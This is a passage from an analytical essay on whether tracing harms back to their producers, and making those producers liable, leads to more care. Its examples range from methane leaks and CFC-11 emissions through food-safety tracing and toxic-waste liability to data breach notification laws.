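Comparing 46 repairs with more than 5,000 alerts is also unfair, because one leaking site can set off several alerts. Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026), who help to run the system, give figures by source in *Three years of UNEP’s Methane Alert and Response System*. The system had sent alerts about more than 5,600 plumes from some 1,500 sources. Operators or governments had explained the cause and current state of about 170 of these sources, or 11%, and had stopped the emissions at nearly 25. That is under 2% of all the sources, but about 15% of those with an explanation.

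They also offer a reason for the small number of repairs. According to the feedback they received, most plumes came from short events that the operator had permission for, such as planned maintenance or an emergency release, so there may be nothing left to fix when the alert arrives. Other leaks take months or years to fix. This account is plausible, but it relies on what governments and companies chose to report about their own emissions, and those with an innocent explanation presumably had more reason to respond.

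Permitted events can't be the full explanation. The IEA estimates that methane emissions from oil and gas in 2025 would have been about 6 million tonnes lower if every country had dealt with the traced leaks on the timetable that it and UNEP recommend. That is roughly 7% of the 81 million tonnes that the IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* attributes to oil and gas each year.

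Some of these repairs ought to happen even if operators don't fear being found out, because the leaking gas is worth money. The IEA estimates that about 30% of the possible cuts in fossil-fuel methane would pay for themselves. In those cases, the operator may only need to learn about the leak. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had gone on for decades. Companies sometimes find such savings through their own measurements too. The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026) reports that the Australian producer Woodside discovered that three turbines caused 70% of the methane emissions at one of its facilities.

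The response rate varies widely between countries. Ten countries have reached 80%, and Energy Connects lists Yemen, Argentina and Oman as at or close to 100%. The rate in the United States is 2%, according to *Big Oil's big methane is still a big problem*, an article by the campaign group Earthworks that cites UNEP. The satellites trace leaks in much the same way everywhere, so differences in tracing are unlikely to explain much of this gap. Yemen's operators also seem unlikely to face a greater threat from the courts than American ones do. The figures don't establish why the rates differ, but one plausible explanation is that a ministry dealing with a handful of operators can follow up on an alert more easily than a government dealing with thousands.

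New Energy World reports that countries that answer more alerts also take more action to stop leaks, but adds that a low response rate may reflect technical barriers rather than indifference. The correlation doesn't show that answering leads to repairs, because a government that already cares about methane, or has staff trained to deal with it, will probably do more of both. Similarly, the rise from 1% to 12% within a year may owe more to UNEP's outreach and training than to the images. UNEP expanded its contacts with governments over that period and had trained roughly 2,000 engineers, managers and officials by the end of it.

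A US regulation could have provided a cleaner comparison by attaching a legal duty to much the same kind of evidence that UNEP sends out. Under the Super Emitter Program, which the EPA adopted in 2024, approved outside groups could report any oil or gas site they detected releasing at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour. The operator would then have five days to begin an investigation and fifteen to report back to the agency. In 2025 the EPA postponed the program to January 2027, so nobody yet knows how much difference the duty makes.

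### A banned gas traced to eastern China

In one well-documented case, tracing preceded a large fall in emissions. CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. Under a treaty called the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end its production by 2010. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012. Someone was probably making it again, and the measurements pointed to eastern Asia but did not identify a country.

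Two groups narrowed the search. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers in 2018, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using the gas. Rigby and colleagues' *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which record a spike in the gas when the wind arrives from a place that emits it. The paper combined the timing of the spikes with models of the wind to estimate where the gas came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and it accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The rest remained unexplained, partly because much of the world has no station close enough for the same calculation.

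Emissions then fell quickly. Park and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimated that the region emitted 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019. That was about 10,000 tonnes below the annual average for 2014–2017 and returned emissions to their level before the rise. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

The sequence looks like a success for tracing, and I think it partly was, but the dates complicate it.

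Park and colleagues also tracked two related chemicals that factories release when they make CFC-11. Emissions of these chemicals began to fall one or two years before emissions of CFC-11 did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018. Some of that decline may have come before anybody outside China had raised the alarm. The Chinese government was closing polluting factories at the time as part of a wider campaign, and it began nationwide inspections of foam manufacturers only in mid-2018.

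The atmospheric measurements also traced the gas only to a region, not to a factory. That pointed to a government that had signed the treaty, could inspect any foam plant in the country, and had its international standing to protect. Tracing a harm to such a government may be enough, because the government can then find the factories responsible. UNEP's methane alerts usually locate the source more precisely than the CFC-11 studies did, but many go to governments that have made no comparable commitment covering the leak.

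### Factory pipes and farm fields

American rivers seem to offer a much larger comparison. A factory usually discharges its waste through a pipe, where an inspector can sample it. Nitrate from fertilizer and manure washes off fields when it rains and mixes with nitrate from hundreds of other farms before it reaches a river, so it can't be traced to a particular farm. Factories have cut their discharges a great deal since the 1970s, but farms mostly haven't cut their runoff, which the EPA ranks as the leading source of the remaining pollution in the country's rivers and streams.

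But the law also treats factories and farms differently. The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires a factory to hold a permit for its outfall, stay within the permit's limits, and report its own measurements to regulators, but it requires no such permit for ordinary farm runoff. A factory that exceeds its limits can face penalties, while a farmer whose fertilizer ends up in the river generally can't. The two groups would therefore probably have behaved differently even if inspectors could have traced all the nitrate to the fields it came from. The costs differ too, since a factory can treat the flow from one pipe, while reducing runoff means changing how thousands of farmers spread fertilizer.

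Difficulty of tracing only partly explains the legal difference. The Act exempts water that drains from irrigated fields even when it leaves through a ditch or pipe, where an inspector could sample it as easily as a factory's waste.

In Iowa, a water utility traced farm pollution to drainage districts, but its lawsuit against them failed. Des Moines Water Works, which supplies the city's drinking water, has to remove nitrate from the rivers it draws on. It took samples where underground field drains emptied into the river system, and these traced the nitrate to the districts' drains, though not to individual farms. In 2015 it sued the districts responsible for the drains, in three counties upstream. In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court held that drainage districts were immune from claims for damages, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

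## Did food producers become safer when outbreaks and recalls could be traced to them?

Food from many farms gets mixed before people eat it, much as nitrate from many fields gets mixed before it reaches Des Moines. The law is harsher on food, though. American food sellers are generally strictly liable for illnesses their products cause, so a producer usually has something to lose if investigators identify it. Since 1996, US health officials have become much better at linking sick people to what they ate, and illness fell most in the states that put the most into the new methods. Producers probably took more care as a result, but it is harder to say how much of that came from fear of being caught and how much from learning what had gone wrong.

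### From the plate back to the farm

In December 2003, officials found the first US case of mad cow disease, in Washington State. They took about a week to establish that the cow had come from Canada, and they never found all of its herd mates. *Traceability, Liability and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Sumner and Pouliot, 2006) begins with this case and then models how such gaps in tracing affect the care producers take over food safety.

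Their model has farms, consumers and marketers, which are the firms that pack, process or sell the food. Either a farm or a marketer can contaminate it. A consumer who falls ill can identify the marketer with probability T_m, and the marketer then pays for the harm. If a farm was at fault, the marketer can identify which one with probability T_f and recover the money from it. A farm therefore pays for the harm it causes with probability T_m × T_f.

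Harms that nobody traces still cost producers something, because consumers pay less for food they consider risky. But consumers know only how risky the food is on average. If there are N equal farms, a farm that prevents a dollar of untraced harm raises the price for everyone and gets back only 1/N of the gain. Adding the two effects gives the share of each dollar of prevented harm that returns to whoever prevented it:

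- for a marketer, T_m + (1 − T_m)/M, where M is the number of marketers
- for a farm, T_m·T_f + (1 − T_m·T_f)/N

This share plays the part that q played for a lone producer. The table works it out for a farm.

| Consumer identifies marketer (T_m) | Marketer identifies farm (T_f) | 1 farm | 10 farms | 1,000 farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
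| 80% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

When a single farm supplies the whole market, tracing is unnecessary because everyone knows which farm is responsible. As the number of farms grows, each farm earns less through prices for producing safe food, until tracing is its only incentive. With 1,000 farms, perfect records between farm and marketer add 40 cents on the dollar to a farm's incentive if sick consumers usually identify the marketer, but only 5 cents if they seldom do. Sumner and Pouliot's 2008 journal version likewise finds that food gets less safe as the number of farms and marketers grows, and that weak tracing from consumers to marketers also reduces farms' incentive to produce safe food.

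The model treats the efforts of farms and marketers as independent. In practice, a packer can wash a farmer's pesticide off the fruit, but it has less reason to do so if it can make the farm pay for any harm.

It also assumes that every traced victim is paid in full, which overstates compensation because hardly any food poisonings lead to a lawsuit. Sumner and Pouliot cite a study of 175 suits over contaminated food that US courts decided between 1987 and 1997. Victims won compensation in 31% of them, with a median award of about $25,600. Victims who could name the pathogen, the microbe that made them ill, won almost 42% of the time, which implies a rate of roughly 22% for the rest. Part of that gap may be because people with strong cases are more likely to have had laboratory tests. The study also leaves out claims that settled before a court decision, as most do.

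For food, q is low. According to Roberts (2018), in *Food Safety Economics*, only one in a thousand US foodborne illnesses can be attributed to a particular pathogen, food or company. By the arithmetic for a single harm, a chance that small should have no effect on how much care producers take.

But food producers incur large costs all at once. When investigators tie a few dozen patients to one brand, its owner has to recall the product and clean the plant, and it may lose customers for years. Those costs depend only loosely on how many of the illnesses investigators trace. A producer's incentive to clean its equipment more often therefore depends on the chance that investigators trace the outbreak, which can be far higher than the chance that they trace any given patient's illness.

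### What a buyer can put in a contract

Most suppliers sell to another business in the supply chain, not directly to consumers, and their contract with that business determines how much a food safety failure costs them when it is traced to them.

*Traceability, Moral Hazard, and Food Safety* (Starbird, Amanor-Boadu and Roberts, 2008) works out how reliable tracing must be before a supplier chooses a safer process. The answer depends partly on how much of its loss the buyer can recover from the supplier. Suppose a safer process costs an extra $200 per lot and cuts the chance of contamination from 3% to 1%. A contaminated lot costs the buyer $50,000, and the contract lets the buyer recover $20,000 of that from the supplier responsible. If tracing always worked, the safer process would save the supplier an average of 2% × $20,000 = $400 per lot. The supplier therefore adopts it only if tracing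 works at least half the time. If the buyer could recover the full $50,000, tracing would need to work only one time in five.

By the same arithmetic, a buyer can use a contract to make up for weak tracing. If tracing works only a quarter of the time, the buyer can restore the supplier's incentive by raising the penalty from $20,000 to $40,000, or by paying a bonus that the supplier forfeits when a problem is traced to it. Resende-Filho and Hurley (2012), in *Information Asymmetry and Traceability Incentives for Food Safety*, conclude from a model of such payments that compulsory tracing won't necessarily make food safer. If a law made tracing perfect in this example, the buyer could cut the penalty to $10,000 and get the same care as before.

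This has limits, because a small farm may not be able to pay $40,000, and a buyer has little reason to offer a bonus unless it expects its own customers to trace illness to it.

USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Safety Innovation in the United States* describes how large fast-food chains began demanding safer beef from their suppliers while grocers generally did not. Traceability may be part of the reason. Someone who gets sick from a restaurant hamburger can often say where they ate it, but a grocer can argue that a sick customer may have undercooked the beef at home. However, the agency's survey did not find that slaughter plants selling under their own brand invested more in safety, although a brand ought to make a plant easier to blame.

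### Matching bacteria from different patients

In 1993, hamburgers from the fast-food chain Jack in the Box made more than 700 people ill and killed four. Health workers took 39 days to establish that the cases were connected, according to Krisberg (2016). Three years later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, launched the PulseNet network to connect cases faster.

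A PulseNet laboratory uses enzymes to cut up the DNA of bacteria from a patient's sample, then separates the pieces on a gel in an electric field. The pattern of bands serves as a fingerprint. If bacteria from patients in several states have matching fingerprints, the patients probably ate the same contaminated food. Investigators interview them to identify the food, then follow shipping records back to the producer. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The state of food safety* (2016), outbreaks that cross state lines are often the deadliest and the hardest to trace, because people eating the same product a thousand miles away get no warning from a cluster in one town.

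PulseNet only connects patients with one another, so it mainly helps investigators notice outbreaks. They still have to find the product and its producer.

The network grew unevenly. It began with 10 laboratories testing for a single bacterium, *E. coli* O157:H7, and had 46 state laboratories five years later (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, *PulseNet*, 2001). States also differed in how many samples they tested, mostly for lack of money. *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet* (Scharff, Besser and colleagues, 2016) treated these differences as a natural experiment. It examined how reported illnesses in each state from 1994 to 2009 varied with whether the state had joined and how many samples it had tested that year and the year before, controlling for population, income, region and year.

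The lag matters because testing can raise reported illness before it reduces it. When a state tests more, it finds more outbreaks, and the publicity prompts more sick people to see a doctor. Any drop in illness from improvements in producers' behaviour would come later. The raw data roughly fit this pattern. At first, the ten states that tested most per head recorded more *Salmonella* outbreaks than the ten that tested least. Later, they had markedly fewer illnesses relative to the low-testing states.

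The table gives the main estimates, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. Most people with food poisoning never get a laboratory test, so the study multiplies the reported *Salmonella* cases by about 29.

| | *Salmonella* | *E. coli* O157:H7 | *Listeria* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported illnesses averted in a year | 9,096 (8,504 to 9,686) | 364 (274 to 453) | 27 (−38 to 92) |
| All illnesses averted in a year | 266,522 | 9,489 | 56 |
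| Illnesses averted by faster recalls | 16,994 (3,750 to 33,021) | 2,819 (2,480 to 6,943) | not estimated |

The first row is from a chapter by Scharff and Hedberg in Roberts, and the others are from Healio's *CDC's PulseNet significantly reduces incidence, impact of foodborne illness* (2016).

The narrow interval for *Salmonella* overstates the certainty of the estimate. It comes from one statistical model, which the researchers prefer because it suits counts of illnesses. Two other models estimate that about 15,800 and 19,800 reported cases were averted. All three show a reduction, so the direction of the effect looks more certain than its size.

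The last row is from a separate calculation. The researchers examined 15 ground-beef recalls and five large *Salmonella* outbreaks from 2007 and 2008, and estimated that about 19,800 more people would have fallen ill if the recalls had come later. That is 7% of the total 276,000 illnesses averted.

Other research on recalls helps explain why that share is so small. *Salmonella* recalls that follow reports of illness happen longer after production than other recalls and recover a smaller percentage of the meat, according to *Assessment of Meat and Poultry Product Recalls Due to Salmonella Contamination*. By the time enough people are ill for a pattern to be visible, customers have eaten much of the meat. In the ground-beef recalls that Scharff and colleagues studied, companies recovered between none and two-thirds of the contaminated product.

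### Fear or feedback?

If faster recalls account for only 7% of the prevented illnesses, Scharff and colleagues think the rest were prevented mostly because producers changed their practices, since PulseNet had made lawsuits and damage to their reputations more likely. Scharff sums up the companies' reaction as "This risk is too big for us" in Ohio State University's *EHE's Robert Scharff examines impact of CDC's PulseNet*.

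Traceability plausibly made food producers safer, and at least one case could have frightened them. In 2008, PulseNet detected an outbreak that was traced to the Peanut Corporation of America. The company went bankrupt and its president was sentenced to 28 years in prison. Scharff, in Reason's *Here's a Federal Program That Actually Does Prevent Foodborne Illnesses*, calls this a strong deterrent to other food executives. Prison can also deter the head of a company that is too poor to pay damages.

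But the study measured illness, not what producers spent on safety or changed in their plants. The researchers had no figures for the industry's costs, and Ohio State University acknowledges that nobody knows how many of the prevented illnesses were due to improvements in fields and factories rather than to better-informed governments and consumers.

The comparison between states is also poorly suited to detecting deterrence. A meatpacker that sells in forty states can't be careful only with the beef it sends to states with good laboratories. If fear of PulseNet made national producers safer, illness should have fallen everywhere, including in states that hadn't joined, and a comparison of states would miss it. The comparison probably picks up more local effects, such as greater care by restaurants and producers that sell mostly within one state, or health departments shutting down contaminated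 kitchens sooner. So the study may well understate how much PulseNet deterred large producers, but it doesn't measure that effect.

Federal meat safety rules probably don't explain the fall attributed to PulseNet. After the Jack in the Box outbreak, the federal government required meat plants to identify and control the points where contamination could occur. Because this reform applied across the country, it should have lowered illness in early and late adopters alike, and the controls for year should remove most of its effect. Lasting differences between states aren't a good explanation either, because one of the models allows for them and finds a larger reduction. Restaurant inspections are harder to rule out, because a state may have expanded them at the same time as its laboratory.

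The evidence on *Listeria* does not clearly fit the idea that traceability deters unsafe production. *Listeriosis Outbreaks and Associated Food Vehicles, United States, 1998–2008* found that reported outbreaks rose from one every four years to more than two a year, and attributed most of this ninefold increase to better detection through PulseNet. A producer with *Listeria* in its plant was therefore much more likely to be identified. Yet Scharff and colleagues found no significant fall in *Listeria* illnesses. The disease is rare enough that they could easily have missed a real improvement, and the later outbreaks were shorter and smaller.

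Even if producers made all the improvements, they may not have acted out of fear, because they also learn from tracing what went wrong. A company that traces its *Salmonella* to a leaking roof can fix the roof, and competitors who read about it can fix theirs. John Besser of the CDC, one of the study's co-authors, says in the Ohio State University article that a significant part of the benefit comes from such feedback to the industry and its regulators.

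The distinction hardly matters for public health, since people are spared an illness either way, but it matters a great deal for the question of incentives. If a firm would have fixed the roof once it knew of the problem, whether or not it could be blamed, the repair is not evidence that the threat of blame makes firms more careful.

### What the almond growers learned

Tracing affected California's almond industry first through feedback and then through fear. In 2000 and 2001 a rare strain of *Salmonella* made at least 168 people ill, nearly all of them in Canada, and investigators traced it to raw almonds from California. They found the same strain in the orchards. Few people had thought of almonds as a likely source before then, because bacteria don't multiply on dry nuts, though they can survive there for a long time. Growers couldn't have feared blame for a hazard they didn't know about,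 so the industry first gained knowledge from the tracing.

Treating almonds to kill bacteria was still optional then. In 2004, health officials linked a second outbreak, with patients in a dozen US states and Canada, to almonds from Paramount Farms, a large Californian company. Paramount recalled about 13 million pounds of almonds. The industry then sought a mandatory rule. Since September 2007, the US Department of Agriculture has required companies to treat almonds sold in North America, with few exceptions, to reduce any *Salmonella* at least ten-thousandfold.

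The industry probably learned less about biology from the second outbreak than from the first, but the second came with a huge recall, and the industry accepted a costly rule only after that recall. This suggests that fear of further losses mattered too. The second outbreak also showed that the first had not been a freak event, so the sequence doesn't completely separate the fear of losses from what the industry learned about the risk.

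The California almond industry wanted treatment to be mandatory. Shoppers worried about California almonds in general, not those of one company, so each company benefited when the others treated their nuts and could save money by not treating its own. Sumner and Pouliot write that the state's pistachio growers also used collective rules to deal with free-riding.

### Reading the whole genome

Investigators using the older fingerprints could confuse two strains that shared a pattern. Between 2013 and 2019, US agencies replaced the fingerprints with whole-genome sequencing, which reads almost all of a bacterium's DNA. Laboratories add the sequences to a public library, where investigators can match bacteria from a patient with bacteria swabbed from a factory drain years earlier.

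Brown, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program*, studied outbreaks that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated between 1999 and 2019. They compared *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and *Listeria*, the main pathogens in the program's library of genome sequences, with 19 other causes of food poisoning. Each additional 1,000 sequences in the library was associated with about 6 fewer recorded illnesses a year per sequenced pathogen. The largest collection in their data held 111,000 sequences, which would mean about 670 fewer illnesses a year if the relationship were linear. After adjusting for unreported cases, they valued the health benefits at nearly $500m in 2019, against about $22m in public spending.

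Sequencing raises the chance that an illness is recorded, so recorded illnesses would have risen if the true number had stayed the same. The true number therefore fell by a larger percentage than the recorded number did.

The weakness is that only three pathogens received the treatment, and their libraries all grew steadily after 2013. Anything else that reduced those three in the same years would look like an effect of sequencing. The most obvious alternative is the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, whose main rules took effect from 2016. Brown and colleagues include variables for the dates when the FDA proposed, finalized and implemented the rules. But those variables take the same value for every pathogen in a given year, so they can't account for the rules working better against *Salmonella* than against, say, a virus in shellfish.

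In their theoretical model, sequencing makes food safer by encouraging firms to invest, helping them find where contamination gets in, and ending outbreaks sooner. The data combine these three effects, as the PulseNet data did. Brown and colleagues all worked for the FDA, which runs much of the sequencing program, and the CDC paid for the PulseNet study and employed three of its six authors. An independent replication would be useful, though these ties don't make the results wrong.

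### When tracing makes recalls smaller

PulseNet and sequencing trace illness back to a producer. Producers can also keep records that trace food by lot, a batch packed or processed together under one code. When something goes wrong, these records let a company recall one morning's production instead of a month's.

When officials can't yet trace an outbreak to a producer, the losses can spread across a whole industry. In September 2006, during an *E. coli* outbreak, the FDA advised Americans not to eat fresh bagged spinach from any producer. Investigators later traced the contamination to one day's production at one plant. In 2008, officials told people to avoid tomatoes during a *Salmonella* outbreak that hot peppers had caused. (The advice still prevented some illnesses, Scharff and Hedberg note in Roberts, because people who avoided tomatoes often avoided salsa too.) Careful spinach and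 tomato growers lost sales too.

An industry's collective reputation suffers when buyers can't tell which member caused a harm. Suppose one of 20 equal producers causes an outbreak. If shoppers can't tell which one, and the industry loses $40m in sales, the culprit loses $2m. If lot records identify it at once, shoppers might avoid only that brand, costing it $15m. The industry loses much less in total, but the culprit loses more than seven times as much, so every producer has more reason to avoid causing an outbreak.

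Scharff and Hedberg add that food companies tend to think nobody should compete on safety, so they don't advertise how safe their products are. This makes it harder for shoppers to tell which companies are safer.

Lot records can also lead producers to take less care, because they make each recall cheaper. Suppose that without lot records, a producer that contaminates its food has a 20% chance of being identified and having to recall $10m of product. With them, the chance is 80% but the recall covers only $2m, so the expected cost of contamination falls from $2m to $1.6m. If being identified also costs the producer $5m in damages and lost customers, regardless of the recall's size, the expected cost instead rises from $3m to $5.6m.

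So lot records should encourage care when a company mainly fears lawsuits and harm to its reputation, and discourage it when the recall is the main expense. Less care in the second case isn't necessarily bad for society, since much of the food destroyed in a broad recall is safe. A faster recall also leaves fewer people ill, which lowers the damages a company has to pay.

Tracing outbreaks to individual companies can also weaken support for industry-wide safety rules. The almond industry adopted a rule for all its companies because one company's outbreak hurt them all. If tracing had protected the companies that weren't at fault, they would have had less reason to care how others treated their almonds.

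Neither Scharff and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues had data on companies' lot records, so their results can't show which of these effects is larger. The FDA's food traceability rule, issued in November 2022, may eventually help. It covers foods such as leafy greens, soft cheeses, shell eggs and nut butters. Companies that grow, pack, process, ship or receive these foods must record lot codes at set points in the supply chain and give the records to the FDA within 24 hours of a request. The original compliance date was January 2026, but Congress has told the agency not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028. Some large grocers, including Walmart and Kroger, have asked their suppliers for similar records sooner, which will make it harder to compare food safety before and after the deadline.

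## If the producer is known, how much depends on whether the law makes it pay?

Des Moines Water Works knew whose drains had carried nitrate into its rivers, but it collected nothing because the drainage districts were immune from damages. One lawsuit can't show how much such an immunity changes behaviour. To measure that, researchers need a law that changes what polluters have to pay without changing how easy they are to identify. US rules on toxic waste and oil wells have done this a few times. Polluters generally took more care when they stood to pay more, and firms that couldn't have covered the harm themselves responded most strongly. Laws that change how easy a producer is to identify without also changing its chances in court are harder to find. The nearest cases concern stolen data and guns.

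### Factories whose parent companies no longer had to pay

Since 1987, larger American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The EPA publishes the figures, so anyone can look up what a plant put into the ground. Cleaning up the average site on the federal priority list costs $43m, and under the 1980 law known as Superfund, the polluter has to pay even if it was careful. A subsidiary that owns one plant may not have $43m. The plant's location used to determine whether the parent company then had to pay the rest.

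In regions with about half of the reporting plants, federal courts held a parent company liable if it controlled its subsidiary or, in some places, if it merely had the power to. Elsewhere, a parent usually paid only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Parents in the first set of regions then had much less to lose from an insolvent subsidiary, while little changed for parents elsewhere.

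*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares the two groups of plants from 1994 to 2003. It measures each plant against others with the same parent and others that used the same chemical. Ground pollution at the newly shielded plants rose by 5–9% relative to the rest. These plants also made fewer changes to equipment and processes to prevent pollution. On average, about 5% of the yearly records for a plant and chemical showed such a change, and the ruling lowered that share by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, or roughly 16–35%. Production and employment hardly changed, so higher output doesn't explain the extra pollution.

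Unlike the PulseNet study, this one could measure what producers did as well as the harm that followed, because process changes are a form of care. Several checks support the link to liability. Plants without a parent company showed no rise in ground pollution. Air and water pollution, which Superfund cleanups rarely involve, didn't change significantly at the shielded plants. The rise in ground pollution came from subsidiaries with below-median credit scores, which fits the judgment-proof model, since a solvent subsidiary pays for its own cleanup whether or not its parent is liable.

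The 5–9% figure is less reliable than these checks suggest. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution. Zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logs. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) show in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* that this common method produces estimates that have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign. They reran one of the main regressions on the original data with a Poisson model, which can handle zeros. The estimate changed from +0.047 to −0.050, and its margin of error ranged from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter.

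The two methods give weight to different plants. With logs, a plant that goes from zero to 50 pounds counts about as much as one that goes from 50,000 pounds to 2.5 million. The Poisson model follows total pounds more closely, so a few enormous dumps dominate it. Both results could be right if many plants began putting a little more in the ground while the biggest polluters did not follow that pattern. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, find that the Poisson model can be far from the best choice for data with many zeros and very uneven variation. They tested this on bankruptcies, patents and property investments but not on toxic releases, so it remains unclear whether the ruling raised total pollution.

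This criticism doesn't apply to the drop in process changes, because each record shows only whether the plant made one, and no logarithm is involved. The weakness of this result is that, before the ruling, the plants that later gained protection were making more of these changes than the others. That could mean liability had been working, but part of the drop could also have been a return to normal. Even so, the study provides better evidence that plants took less care than it does that they polluted more.

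### Texas drillers who had to post a bond

*Bestfoods* reduced what some known polluters stood to pay. A Texas law of 2001 did the opposite.

The operator of an oil or gas well is supposed to plug the well when it stops producing, because an open well can leak into groundwater. Texas licenses every operator, so the state knows who operates each well. But an operator could go bankrupt and leave the state to plug its wells, and many operators were tiny, with a fifth taking in less than $27,000 a year.

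Starting in March 2002, the new law required each driller to post a bond when it next renewed its annual licence. In effect, the driller had to buy insurance against damage it couldn't afford to pay for. Insurers based the price on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). So a driller with a bad record began paying for its risks before they caused any harm.

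Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that environmental outcomes improved substantially among small firms. The detailed estimates are in the paper's online appendix. Firms leaving the industry abandoned 65% fewer wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of the rules that protect water fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. Violations by large drillers did not change meaningfully, as one would expect if they had always been able to pay for their damage.

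Some of the improvement came from drillers leaving. In the year the bond took effect, the share of firms that quit rose from about 9% to 15%. Among the smallest fifth of firms it rose from about 17% to 28%, and among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. The firms with the worst environmental records tended to leave, and most of their production passed to larger firms with better records. The percentage improvements therefore overstate how much more careful any particular driller became, though it makes no difference to people who drink the groundwater whether a bad driller reforms or closes.

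A bond also gives an insurer a reason to check on the driller, and it can keep a firm out of business if no insurer will cover it. Boomhower's results combine these effects with the deterrent effect of liability. The blowout figures are weaker than the others because blowouts are rare and Boomhower couldn't reliably match them to individual firms, which makes it impossible to check that the decline happened among small drillers. Other new rules are an unlikely explanation, since those Texas introduced for oil and gas producers in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural.

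### Risky work moves to firms that cannot pay

Texas made small firms liable and also required them to buy coverage. A law that only makes small firms liable may encourage large firms to leave the dangerous work to them.

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the product. The plant discharged Kepone illegally into the James River in Virginia, and its fumes sometimes stopped the traffic outside. The source was easy to identify. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8m, but the firm was by then worth $32 and never paid the fine.

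Alberini and Austin (1999) tell this story in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* to introduce the statistical question of whether strict liability makes such arrangements common. American states have their own versions of Superfund for less serious sites. In 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable, and by 1995, 40 did. The rest used a negligence standard. The published version (Alberini and Austin, 2002) reports that strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe, and that smaller firms were associated with more releases in the states that had strict liability.

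*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) found that states with strict liability tended to have more spills of some chemicals. The spills may have led to the laws, because states with bad spills have the most reason to toughen their laws. In the 1999 version, strict liability appeared to reduce the severity of spills only after the analysis modelled which states would adopt it. The first finding therefore depends on having modelled the states' choices correctly. The data are also statewide totals and don't include what firms spent on precautions.

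Alberini and Austin suggest that the second finding reflects large firms handing risky work to small ones, or spinning it off. This is plausible, but existing small firms may instead have become less careful when their state switched from negligence to strict liability, as the judgment-proof model predicts. State totals can't distinguish the two explanations.

A newer paper by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, follows individual American oil and gas wells as they change owners. It finds that low-revenue wells are sold especially often, and that the buyers tend to be lower-revenue firms. Wells produce similar amounts after a sale, but their owners are less likely to plug them. Although the state can still look up each well's owner, the new owner often has less money to pay for plugging.

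Large companies can also keep dangerous work in distant subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study of the 67 largest American chemical groups, which found that their most polluting sites were overwhelmingly several layers of ownership away from the parent. The layers may have other origins, such as old takeovers, but they have given parents more protection from liability since *Bestfoods*.

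### Telling people who lost their data

In all of these cases the polluter was already known, and the law changed what it might have to pay. Data breach laws instead affect whether victims know who was at fault.

When a thief borrows money in someone's name, the victim usually can't tell where the thief got her details. A shop, hospital or employer may have lost them years earlier and said nothing. In 2003, California began requiring firms to tell people about such losses, and other states followed at different times.

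A breach notice names the firm, but often gives the customer little basis for a lawsuit. If three firms have each lost her details, the threshold rule may leave her with no compensation. American courts also dismissed many early lawsuits because customers couldn't show that the breach had caused them any loss yet. Notification laws therefore come fairly close to testing the effect of reputation without damages. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) likewise describes firms' desire to protect their reputation and sales as the main incentive these laws are supposed to rely on, with the threat of lawsuits second.

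Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared identity theft reports filed with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, as states adopted disclosure laws between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of the identity thefts with a known cause, so the laws would have prevented only about 2% of identity theft overall.

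Even this small effect is uncertain. A 2008 draft of the same study, which had fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect, as the blog post *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) noted. The true effect on firms could also be larger than 6.1%, because a comparison of states would miss much of a national bank's response, as it would a national meatpacker's, and because a notice may prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored.

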